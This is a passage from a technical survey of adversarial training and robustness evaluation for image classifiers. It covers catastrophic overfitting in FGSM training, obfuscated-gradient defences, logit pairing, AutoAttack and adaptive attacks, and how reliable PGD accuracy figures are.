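A very small network with a single layer of four filters also collapsed, around epoch 6, when Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained it at $\epsilon = 10/255$. One of the four filters had become an edge detector that greatly amplifies fine noise. A small random change to the image then switched many of the network's units on or off, which changed the gradient. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not trace the collapse to particular filters in the deep network.

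Wong and colleagues' remedy is early stopping. At the end of each epoch, the training program runs a five-step PGD attack on one batch of training images. If accuracy under this attack has suddenly dropped, the program stops training and keeps an earlier version of the network. With early stopping, plain FGSM training reached 38.9% robust accuracy, and the version with $\alpha = 2\epsilon$ reached 40.4%. But accuracy on unaltered images was only about 71% in both cases, roughly 15 points lower than in a full run, because the collapse came before the network had finished learning.

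Researchers distinguish this failure from robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack slowly declines on test images but stays high on training images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw this milder decline even in runs without a collapse, and considered the two problems separate.

### Diversity or length

Wong and colleagues suspected that plain FGSM fails because its examples are too uniform. FGSM changes each pixel by only $-\epsilon$, 0 or $\epsilon$, so a network might learn to resist only those changes. As evidence, they attacked a collapsed network with PGD and found that the successful changes fell between the original value and the limit more often than they did for a robust network. On this account, a random start helps because it also produces changes of intermediate size.

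Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested whether this diversity matters by removing the intermediate values from PGD. They trained a network with ten-step PGD but moved every pixel of the final image to one of its two limits before each weight update. The network reached 50.6% robust accuracy, against 50.5% with ordinary ten-step PGD and 0.0% with FGSM, which also produces almost only corner points. So training on corner points alone can make a network as robust as ordinary PGD does, as long as the attack picks good ones.

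They proposed instead that the random start works by shortening the perturbation. The argument needs only one pixel. Let $\epsilon$ be 1, and suppose the gradient pushes the pixel upwards. Its perturbation starts at a uniform random value between −1 and 1, increases by $\alpha$, and is clipped at 1.

With $\alpha = 1.25$, every pixel that starts above −0.25 reaches the limit. That is 62.5% of them. The other 37.5% start between −1 and −0.25 and end evenly spread between 0.25 and 1. The average squared change of the pixels that reach the limit is 1, and for the rest it is

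$$\frac{1}{0.75}\int_{0.25}^{1} u^2\,du = 0.4375.$$

The overall average is $0.625 \times 1 + 0.375 \times 0.4375 \approx 0.789$, and its square root is about 0.89. FGSM moves every pixel by the full limit, so in root-mean-square terms the random start with $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$ gives a perturbation about 0.89 times as long. The general formula, for step sizes up to $2\epsilon$ and an image of $d$ pixel values, is

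$$\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3} + \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}.$$

As $\alpha$ goes to zero, only the random noise remains, and the length falls to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or about 0.58, of FGSM's. (The formula assumes that a pixel's own starting value does not affect the sign of its gradient. If the gradient always pushed pixels away from their original values, a step of $1.25\epsilon$ would take every one of them to the limit.)

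FGSM works better with a shorter perturbation because it uses one gradient to approximate the loss as linear, and the error of that approximation grows roughly with the square of the distance. At 0.89 of the length, the error should be about a fifth smaller. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this on networks by setting a growing share of the entries in FGSM perturbations to zero. The largest change to any pixel stayed at $\epsilon$ while the total length fell, and the linear approximation became more accurate.

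Their account fits the step-size results of Wong and colleagues well. The lengths below come from the formula, and the accuracies come from the CIFAR-10 experiment at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

| Training | Length relative to FGSM | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, $\alpha = \epsilon$ | 0.82 | 44.0% |
| Random start, $\alpha = 1.25\epsilon$ | 0.89 | 46.1% |
| Random start, $\alpha = 2\epsilon$ | 1.00 | 0.0% |
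| No random start | 1.00 | 0.0% |

Robustness rises with the length of the perturbation until training collapses. Wong and colleagues put the threshold at a step size of about 11/255, which corresponds to a length of 0.92.

If this account is right and only the length matters, FGSM without randomness should also work when its step shrinks by the same proportion, from 8/255 to about 7/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained five networks of each kind, with early stopping. Robust accuracy was 36.4% with ordinary FGSM, 45.6% with the random start and 45.4% with the shorter step. The last two differ by less than the variation between runs, which is strong evidence that randomness is unnecessary at $\epsilon = 8/255$.

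### Larger perturbation limits

If the random start only shortens the perturbation by about a tenth, it should delay the collapse rather than prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that the random start raised the largest workable limit on CIFAR-10 from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was 0%. The table gives their results without early stopping, averaged over five runs. SVHN is a collection of photographs of house numbers.

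| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | SVHN, 8/255 | SVHN, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 45.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% | 42.1% | 24.0% |
| PGD, 2 steps | 48.4% | 9.9% | 47.3% | 14.3% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 50.0% | 33.2% | 52.1% | 38.3% |

On SVHN the random start failed even at 8/255, the limit where it had succeeded on CIFAR-10. Two steps of PGD were not always enough either. The 9.9% figure has a standard deviation of 14 points, which means some of the five networks collapsed and others did not. At $\epsilon = 16/255$, early stopping raised the random-start method to 22.2%, still well below the 30.7% that PGD training reached with early stopping.

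GradAlign is the remedy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\bigl(1 - \cos(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta, x + \eta, y))\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a random point in the box and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows when the gradient at the image and the gradient at the random point differ in direction, so the network cannot cheaply bend the loss to mislead FGSM. No network trained this way collapsed in their main experiments, at limits up to 16/255. The price is a second round of backpropagation through the gradient itself, which made training about three times slower than plain FGSM training. It then costs about as much as five-step PGD training by the pass count, so much of the saving disappears.

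Their ImageNet results contradict the pattern. At 2/255 and 4/255, plain FGSM training did not collapse, and it was slightly more robust than the random-start version (30.6% against 27.8% at 4/255). At 6/255 the random-start network collapsed after about three epochs and ended at 0.1%, while the plain one reached 20.6%. The random start shortens the perturbation, which should have made a collapse less likely. Andriushchenko and Flammarion were unable to repeat the ImageNet runs with different random seeds, so this may be an unlucky run, but their account does not explain it.

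### Recovery after a collapse

Li and colleagues offered another explanation for the random start in the same year. They trained networks with Wong and colleagues' method and measured accuracy under attack every ten batches instead of once per epoch. One network seemed to have trained without trouble when checked only at the end of each epoch, but measuring every ten batches showed that its robust accuracy had dropped suddenly and recovered within a few batches. In a second network with the same settings, robust accuracy also dropped but never recovered.

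They concluded that the random start lets a network escape from catastrophic overfitting but does not prevent it. After a collapse, the gradient at a random point may still lead to a damaging change to the input, as it did when R+FGSM attacked masked networks. The next few updates then train the network on real adversarial examples again.

To test this, they removed the random start and trained with plain FGSM. They checked accuracy under PGD every 20 batches and, whenever it fell sharply, switched to PGD training for a few batches to recover. The network's robustness collapsed and recovered several times, but the network still ended up robust. When they put the random start back, collapses became much rarer.

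That last observation agrees with the length account, since FGSM stays accurate for longer when the perturbation is shorter. The two explanations are compatible, because shortening makes collapses less frequent and a gradient from a random point may help to undo those that happen. Andriushchenko and Flammarion have more direct evidence for the length account, since they matched the random start using a shorter step with no randomness. But they used early stopping in that comparison, so it is weak evidence about whether randomness helps a network recover. Li and colleagues did not try a shorter step on its own.

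The random start was unreliable in long runs. Li and colleagues trained 25 networks with different random seeds on a 100-epoch schedule, and every one collapsed before epoch 70. They kept the random start and added the short bursts of PGD training to guard against collapse. They also tried using this faster training at a limit of 4/255 for the first 70 epochs, followed by at most ten epochs of PGD training at 8/255. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a small network.

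| Training | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One FGSM step, random start | 46.1% | 12 |
| The same, with bursts of PGD when needed | 48.4% | 28 |
| Cheap training first, then PGD | 53.1% | 41 |
| PGD throughout | 51.7% | 166 |

Switching to PGD near the end gave higher accuracy than using PGD throughout, in a quarter of the time. The smaller limit in the early phase explains some of the gain, since the same change of limit raised the accuracy of PGD training to 52.1%. On a much wider network, switching reached 55.1% in about 4 hours, while PGD throughout reached 54.1% in nearly 17. These 2020 figures were measured against 50-step PGD attacks, and attacks have improved since.

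### The FastAT Benchmark of 2026

By 2026 researchers had published more than twenty fast alternatives to PGD training, usually tested on different networks with different schedules. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented them in one program. For each dataset, they used every method to train the same network for 100 epochs without extra data, and they repeated each run three times. From each run they kept the version of the network that was most accurate under ten-step PGD on a small set of held-out images. This works like early stopping and probably hides many collapses, since even plain FGSM training ends up with robust accuracy well above zero.

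The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a selection of methods. Training time is for CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 2,605 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 2,647 |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 |
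| PGD without weight averaging | 44.33% | 21.44% | 17.04% | 6,954 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 1,902 |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 |

PGD training with weight averaging was the most robust method on both CIFAR datasets. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training and uses it as the final network. On CIFAR-10, three one-step methods came within 0.6 points of PGD's robust accuracy in 37% to 42% of its training time, and NuAT was the only one of the three to exceed 50%. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, LIET was 0.11 points ahead of PGD, which is within the variation between runs.

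These methods all do more than add a random start. NuAT penalises predictions that change in the neighbourhood of an image. It did not repeat its CIFAR-10 result on the harder datasets, where it fell behind even plain FGSM. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from gradients stored earlier in training, which took 18.6 gigabytes of memory on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 4.6 for PGD training. LIET, which Pan and Yao developed with two colleagues, removes label information during training.

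The plain random-start method now looks weak. It averaged 43.09% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, and was 7.4 points behind PGD with weight averaging. ELLE, another one-step method, had a standard deviation of 25 points, so a single run is poor evidence of how good such a method is.

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to all methods, yet they list PGD training both with and without it, and PGD training scores 6.2 points higher with it on CIFAR-10. The one-step methods appear clearly better than PGD when compared with the lower figure. If those methods did use averaging, the higher figure is the fair comparison, and none of them reaches it on CIFAR-10.

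The paper also does not give the perturbation limit or the number of PGD steps used in training. The running times allow a rough estimate of the number of steps. PGD training took about 3.5 times as long as plain FGSM training, and $(k+1)/2 = 3.5$ gives $k = 6$. Any time both methods spent on other work would make the true number higher, so seven steps or slightly more is plausible.

### Attack steps on ImageNet today

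Recent ImageNet models use fewer attack steps than the 2017 recipe, but more than one. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared four robust classifiers with human judgements. Other researchers had trained all four with three-step PGD at $\epsilon = 4/255$. Judging by the number of passes, this takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training and half as much as seven-step PGD.

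| Model | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 44.5 | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.6 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The accuracies come from 1,000 validation images, so each can be off by about three points. All four are far above the 30.2% that Wong and colleagues reached at the same limit in 2020, although AutoAttack is a harder test than the PGD attack they used. The training differed in much more than the number of attack steps. The three larger models trained for 300 epochs, or 1,200 epochs' worth of computation at four passes per update, against 30 for the one-step ResNet-50. They are also much bigger networks and were trained with stronger augmentation (random alterations to the training images, such as crops and colour changes). None of the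 four has a one-step counterpart trained in the same way, so it is unclear how much robustness the second and third steps added.

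## PGD in the evaluation of defences

By early 2018, researchers who proposed a defence usually tested it against PGD or a similar iterative attack, and many new defences seemed to withstand it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the attack limits that each paper had set.

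### Nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues used PGD to attack the defences with L-infinity limits, running it until it converged, which took 100 to 10,000 steps. The limit was 0.031, except for cascade training, where it was 0.015. For the two defences with L2 limits, input transformations and Defense-GAN, they used an attack based on Carlini and Wagner's.

| Defence | Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
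|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | none | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | 15% |
| Detection by distance to neighbouring inputs | none | 5% |
| Thermometer encoding | approximate gradient | 0% |
| Random pruning of units | averaged gradients | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | averaged gradients | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | both | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model | approximate gradient | 9% |
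| Defense-GAN, which replaces images with generated ones | approximate gradient | 55% |

Unmodified attacks were enough to evaluate three of the nine defences. The detector missed adversarial examples made against the classifier alone when the classifier was confident in its wrong answer. The two forms of adversarial training did not obfuscate gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not push either below the accuracy its designers had claimed. Those claims differed greatly. At a perturbation limit of 0.015, PGD training kept over 70% accuracy, compared with about 15% for cascade training.

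PGD needs a gradient, which thermometer encoding removes. The encoding replaces each pixel with a row of zeros and ones. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually changes none of these digits, so the gradient is zero and a sign step leaves the pixel unchanged. The designers wrote their own iterative attack for encoded inputs. Under that attack, a network with the encoding was 50% accurate without adversarial training and 80% with it.

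Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smoother function to compute the gradient. For level $k$ of $l$, the digit is 1 if the pixel $x$ exceeds $k/l$. The substitute is

$$\min(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1),$$

which rises steadily once the pixel passes the threshold, so its slope tells the attacker which way to go. (Their paper says that rounding the substitute down gives the digit. It must mean rounding up.) They named the technique backward pass differentiable approximation. Where a defence returns nearly the image it received, as JPEG compression does, the substitute can simply be the unchanged image. Xu and colleagues later treated their printer in the same way.

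The new attack reduced the accuracy of the network without adversarial training from 50% to 0%, and that of the adversarially trained network from 80% to 30%. PGD training with no encoding had achieved 47%. The designers had trained their network against their own weaker attack, so its training included no examples as strong as these.

Defences that make random choices give a different gradient each time. The pruning method, which randomly switches off units in each layer, was originally tested with a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at every step reduced its accuracy to 9% at a limit of 0.015 and 0% at 0.031. The original evaluation of random resizing and padding reported 32.8% accuracy under its strongest attack and called a more thorough average over the random choices "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues estimated such an average by sampling and reduced accuracy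 to 0.0%.

They also listed symptoms that a gradient attack is failing for the wrong reason:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Transfer or other black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the change does not succeed on every image.
- Random sampling inside the allowed set finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses.
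- A larger limit does not make the attack more successful.

A researcher can run all of these checks with little more than ordinary PGD. Thermometer encoding showed the second symptom in its designers' own results, where transferred examples lowered accuracy to 67% but their white-box attack left it at 80%.

### Adversarial logit pairing

PGD training had survived the re-examination, but nobody had yet shown that it worked on ImageNet. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried it there, in batches of half unaltered and half adversarial images. Training an Inception v3 took about six days on 53 graphics cards. The result was poor, with 3.9% accuracy under attack. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

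$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\bigl(f(x_i),\ f(x'_i)\bigr).$$

$J$ is the ordinary adversarial training loss for a batch of $m$ images, and $f(x)$ is the list of class scores, or logits, before the softmax. $D$ measures the difference between the scores for an image and for its adversarial version, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training trains the network to give both versions the same class, and the pairing term also pushes it to give them nearly the same scores.

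With the penalty, accuracy rose to 27.9%. Kannan and colleagues described this as an improvement from 1.5%, the accuracy of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio's 2016 training method, but their own PGD-trained network, at 3.9%, is the closer comparison. They reported the lowest accuracy under several targeted attacks, with a perturbation limit of 16/255, a step size of at most 2/255 and at most 10 steps. Ten such steps move a pixel by at most 20/255, so a pixel whose random start is near one end of its interval, which is 32/255 wide, cannot reach the other end.

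A few months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ImageNet model that the designers had released. The released test code ran 20 steps of PGD by default, and raising this to 100 lowered accuracy considerably. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged or reached 1,000 steps, with the same limit of 16/255. Under targeted attack, the model classified 0.6% of images correctly and gave the attacker's chosen answer for 98.6%. Under untargeted attack, against which the original paper had not claimed robustness, accuracy was 0.1%.

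The two measurements used different networks. The designers accepted the new result but told Engstrom and colleagues that the published 27.9% came from other models, which they had not released. The 0.6% therefore shows that the released model is not robust, but the original figure remains untested, although the 10-step attack behind it is weak evidence.

Plots of the loss around individual images suggested why the short attack had failed. Close to the image, the loss was sometimes lower and bumpier on the pairing-trained network than on an ordinary one. PGD needed more steps to raise the loss there, but it still made the network give a wrong answer. Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the training objective. It mixed in the loss on unaltered images and used targeted examples, so it no longer minimised the worst loss in the allowed set, which the 2017 formula requires.

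In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of better step settings from that of restarts. They tested networks they had trained themselves and a different released model, which its designers had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. All the attacks were targeted, with a perturbation limit of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the test set had 1,000 images.

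| Training | 10 steps of 2, one start | 400 steps of 4, one start | 400 steps of 4, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released pairing model | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| PGD, half the images adversarial | 25.1% | 13.5% | 9.4% |
| The same, with pairing | 26.3% | 18.7% | 13.5% |
| PGD, all images adversarial | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| The same, with pairing | 25.4% | 19.6% | 16.5% |

The released model looked the most robust of the five under the short attack but was the least robust under the strongest. Restarts usually leave such rankings unchanged, but here PGD had missed far more of one network's weaknesses than of the others'. Pairing added about four points to training on half-adversarial batches, but training on adversarial images alone, without pairing, did better.

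Kannan and colleagues had also proposed two methods that need less computation and use no adversarial examples in training. One, logit squeezing, penalises large class scores and adds random noise to the training images. Mosbach and colleagues trained an MNIST network this way and attacked it with the usual 40 steps of 2.55, at a limit of 76.5. Accuracy was 70.6%, but it fell to 39.0% with 200 steps of 50 and to 5.0% with 10,000 random starts. Under the same attacks, the accuracy of a PGD-trained network fell from 95.2% to 88.0%.

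The last of these attacks takes two million gradients per image, which few researchers would compute for a routine test. But for some images only a few of the 10,000 starts led to a damaging change, so a single run would nearly always have missed it. A gradient-free attack did not achieve the same result with less computation. With one start, it left the logit-squeezing network at 54.1% accuracy, above the 39.0% that a well-tuned single run of PGD reached. Mosbach and colleagues recommended searching over step sizes and numbers of steps, then using many restarts.

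### AutoAttack

Few researchers tune an attack thoroughly against their own defence. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a package designed to need no tuning, which has since become the usual standard. It runs four attacks on each image: two versions of APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

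APGD keeps the sign step and the projection. It starts with a step size of $2\epsilon$. When the loss stops improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far. It also carries over part of the previous move.

The second version of APGD also replaces the cross-entropy loss. That loss can vanish when a network's scores are large, as happened with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein's replacement, the difference of logits ratio, is

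$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the true class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest scores. Suppose the scores are 5, 3 and 1, and the true class has the 5. The cross-entropy loss is 0.14 and the ratio is −0.5. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves the network's answers unchanged, and it leaves the ratio at −0.5, but the cross-entropy loss falls to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the new loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

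The choice of loss mattered more than the step size rule. Croce and Hein compared APGD with ordinary PGD on 43 networks trained for L-infinity robustness. The most reliable version of ordinary PGD, with momentum and steps of $\epsilon/4$, left an average accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with the new loss. APGD left 54.00% and 48.53%, respectively. Compared with ordinary PGD using cross-entropy, changing only the step rule lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and changing only the loss lowered it by 4.4. Running PGD with cross-entropy for longer does not remove the weakness of that loss.

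AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Suppose one attack fools the model on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and another fools it on images 4 to 6. Accuracy is 60% under the first attack and 70% under the second, but only 40% when both must fail.

Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published deterministic networks with AutoAttack. It gave a lower accuracy than originally reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the remaining network, which its designers had tested using a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, the accuracy was 0.03 points higher. APGD alone gave a lower accuracy than published for 21 of the 49 networks with the cross-entropy loss, and for 45 with the new loss.

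The table shows six of the networks. "Reported" is the figure that Croce and Hein list as the earlier claim.

| Network | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 PGD-trained, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| 2017 PGD-trained, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| One-step, random start, CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 45.90% | 43.22% | 43.74% | 53.32% | 43.21% |
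| One-step, random start, MNIST | 88.77% | 86.68% | 86.34% | 88.28% | 83.07% | 82.93% |
| Network with very large scores, CIFAR-10 | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues released scored 44.04%, three points below the listed figure and 1.2 below the 45.21% that Chiang and colleagues had reached with ten restarts of PGD. This is a small correction for a 2017 network tested with a 2020 attack. On MNIST, Square Attack did more damage than either version of APGD to both the PGD-trained network and the one-step network of Wong and colleagues. A gradient-free attack should not do better than gradient-based ones against a model with useful gradients, so PGD had overstated the robustness of both networks. The one-step network lost 5.8 points and the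 PGD-trained one 1.1, so the small gap between the two kinds of training on MNIST was partly due to the test. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in design.

Marius Mosbach had measured 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images for a pre-trained CIFAR-10 network with a published accuracy of 57.4%. That sample left open whether the published figure was too high. The re-test with AutoAttack gave 54.92% on all 10,000 test images, so the published figure was at least about 2.5 points too high.

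Several defences that had been claimed to improve on PGD training proved much less robust than the 2017 network, and the most robust defences were mostly variants of PGD training. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence and did not present it as definitive.

### Attacks fitted to the defence

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) explain in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* why a fixed package of attacks can only be a minimum test. They chose thirteen defences from the main machine learning conferences, each to illustrate a different idea. The designers of nearly all of them had tried adaptive attacks, which are built with knowledge of the particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen using only known techniques. A common fault in the original evaluations was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence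 without adapting it to the new one.

The k-winners-take-all network in the table is among the thirteen. Its activation function keeps the $k$ largest outputs of a layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient is a poor guide for an attack. FAB did not fool the network on any image. Square Attack was the most effective because it needs no gradient. It reduced accuracy to 20.44%, compared with 32.34% for the best gradient attack.

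Some attacks fail because of their loss function, and a better search cannot fix them. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent if a higher value does not mean a stronger attack. For example, if a defence rejects suspicious inputs before classifying them, an attack that only maximises the classification loss may produce an image that the classifier gets badly wrong but the detector rejects. Against several detectors, Tramèr and colleagues instead made the altered image match the internal features of a real image from another class, so that the detector would not flag it.

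They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. The designers had trained with an attack that often failed against their own defence, so the training had included few real adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding had failed in the same way.

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no one can automate adaptive attacks. This is compatible with Croce and Hein's advice. A network that does badly under AutoAttack is not robust, but if it does well, its designers still have to look for an attack of their own.

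### PGD beside AutoAttack in 2026

PGD still appears in published results. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *SDM* that PGD and APGD "have almost become the universal benchmark" for robustness. They also show how PGD with cross-entropy loss can miss an adversarial example that it should find. Their example compares two altered versions of an image, both within 8/255 of the original. In the first, the true class has a probability of 30% and its nearest rival 20%, so the network classifies the image correctly, and the loss is 1.196. In the second, the true class has 35% and its rival 57%, so the network is wrong, but the loss is only 1.057. An attack that keeps the image with the higher loss therefore keeps the one the network classifies correctly.

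The cross-entropy loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the classes other than the true one. Liu and colleagues instead propose maximising, in stages, the gap between the highest-scoring wrong class and the true class. Carlini and Wagner's loss and the difference of logits ratio already compare these two classes, so the criticism applies to PGD in its usual form and much less to AutoAttack.

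Current tables include both PGD and AutoAttack scores for the same networks, so the gap between them is easy to measure. The first six rows below come from Pan and Yao, who tested fast training methods with PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50 and AutoAttack. The rest come from Reznik and colleagues, who list PGD-100 and AutoAttack results on the same 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255.

| Network | PGD steps | PGD | AutoAttack | Gap in points |
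|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 50 | 46.31% | 44.33% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training, weight averaging | 50 | 54.17% | 50.49% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM with random start | 50 | 48.27% | 43.09% | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM-PGI | 50 | 55.82% | 49.89% | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-10, LIET | 50 | 55.97% | 49.99% | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ELLE | 50 | 47.19% | 32.46% | 14.7 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 100 | 46.5% | 42.2% | 4.3 |
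| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 100 | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 100 | 61.7% | 60.1% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 100 | 63.9% | 62.3% | 1.6 |

For networks trained with multi-step PGD, accuracy is about 1.5 to 4.5 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. The gap is larger for the four one-step methods, so PGD overstates their robustness more. LIET beats PGD training with weight averaging by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but trails it by 0.5 under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, the four networks rank in the same order under both attacks.

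Running PGD for more steps does not close the gap with stronger attacks. LIET's accuracy was 56.69% under PGD-10, 56.12% under PGD-20 and 55.97% under PGD-50, and it fell a further 6 points only under a different kind of attack.

The results for ELLE suggest how far PGD can overestimate robustness in a single run. Over three runs, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 points under AutoAttack and 8.8 under PGD-50. If two of the runs scored alike and the third collapsed, the third was about 3% accurate under AutoAttack and about 37% under PGD-50. These two accuracies are a reconstruction from the averages, because Pan and Yao do not list the separate runs.

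Some papers still test defences only with PGD and other older attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* cites Croce and Hein's re-test, including the drops of more than 30 points, but tests its own models only with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Its best MNIST model kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at $\epsilon = 0.2$, while the versions without its training constraint collapsed. The paper describes this robustness as empirical. Its training method uses no adversarial examples and instead penalises the network for reacting strongly to random noise. Logit squeezing also relied on noise, and its 70.6% accuracy on MNIST did not hold when the attack was run with restarts. This similarity is a reason to run AutoAttack on the new model, but it is not evidence that the model would fail.

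Durgule asked whether PGD's path reveals more than the final score. He trained three copies of a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images. One was trained normally, and the other two were trained adversarially with 20-step PGD, one at $\epsilon = 0.1$ and the other at $\epsilon = 0.2$. He then recorded every step of a 20-step attack on 3,000 correctly classified images per network.

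| Training | Unaltered | PGD-20, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | PGD-20, $\epsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.1$ | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% |
| Adversarial, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | 84.43% | 75.26% | 68.24% |

The loss rose along nearly the same curve for the two adversarially trained networks, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their accuracies at $\epsilon = 0.2$ were 60 points apart. Durgule concludes that a smooth or slowly rising loss curve does not measure robustness. He found the number of steps before the first wrong answer more informative because it separated the networks more clearly.

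His evidence for the first conclusion is weak, because he plotted the loss curves at $\epsilon = 0.1$ but took the accuracies from $\epsilon = 0.2$. At $\epsilon = 0.1$ the two networks differ by only 2.3 points, so we would expect similar curves. Curves at $\epsilon = 0.2$ would test the claim properly.

Durgule also measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients. At the first step, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. A similarity as low as 0.20 can be a sign of gradient masking. He did not run AutoAttack, which he suggests for future work, so the 68.24% could be too high.

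### Reading a PGD score

Each image that PGD causes a network to misclassify proves that the network is vulnerable at that input, since anyone can check that the altered image lies within the perturbation limit and is misclassified. Accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A low score is conclusive because no later attack can raise this bound, but a high score shows only that PGD failed to find more adversarial images.

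The number of steps is a poor indicator of how tight the bound is. The published 27.9% for logit pairing came from 10 steps, but the 50-step scores of the four one-step networks were also at least 5 points too high. If other kinds of attack, such as one with a different loss or one without gradients, fail to lower the bound much, that is evidence that it is fairly tight.

Two PGD scores are also hard to compare, because each may be too high by a different amount. LIET's lead of 1.8 points over PGD training was smaller than the difference between their errors. Researchers can trust a ranking more when the networks share a design and a training method, or when the lead is many times larger than the usual gap.

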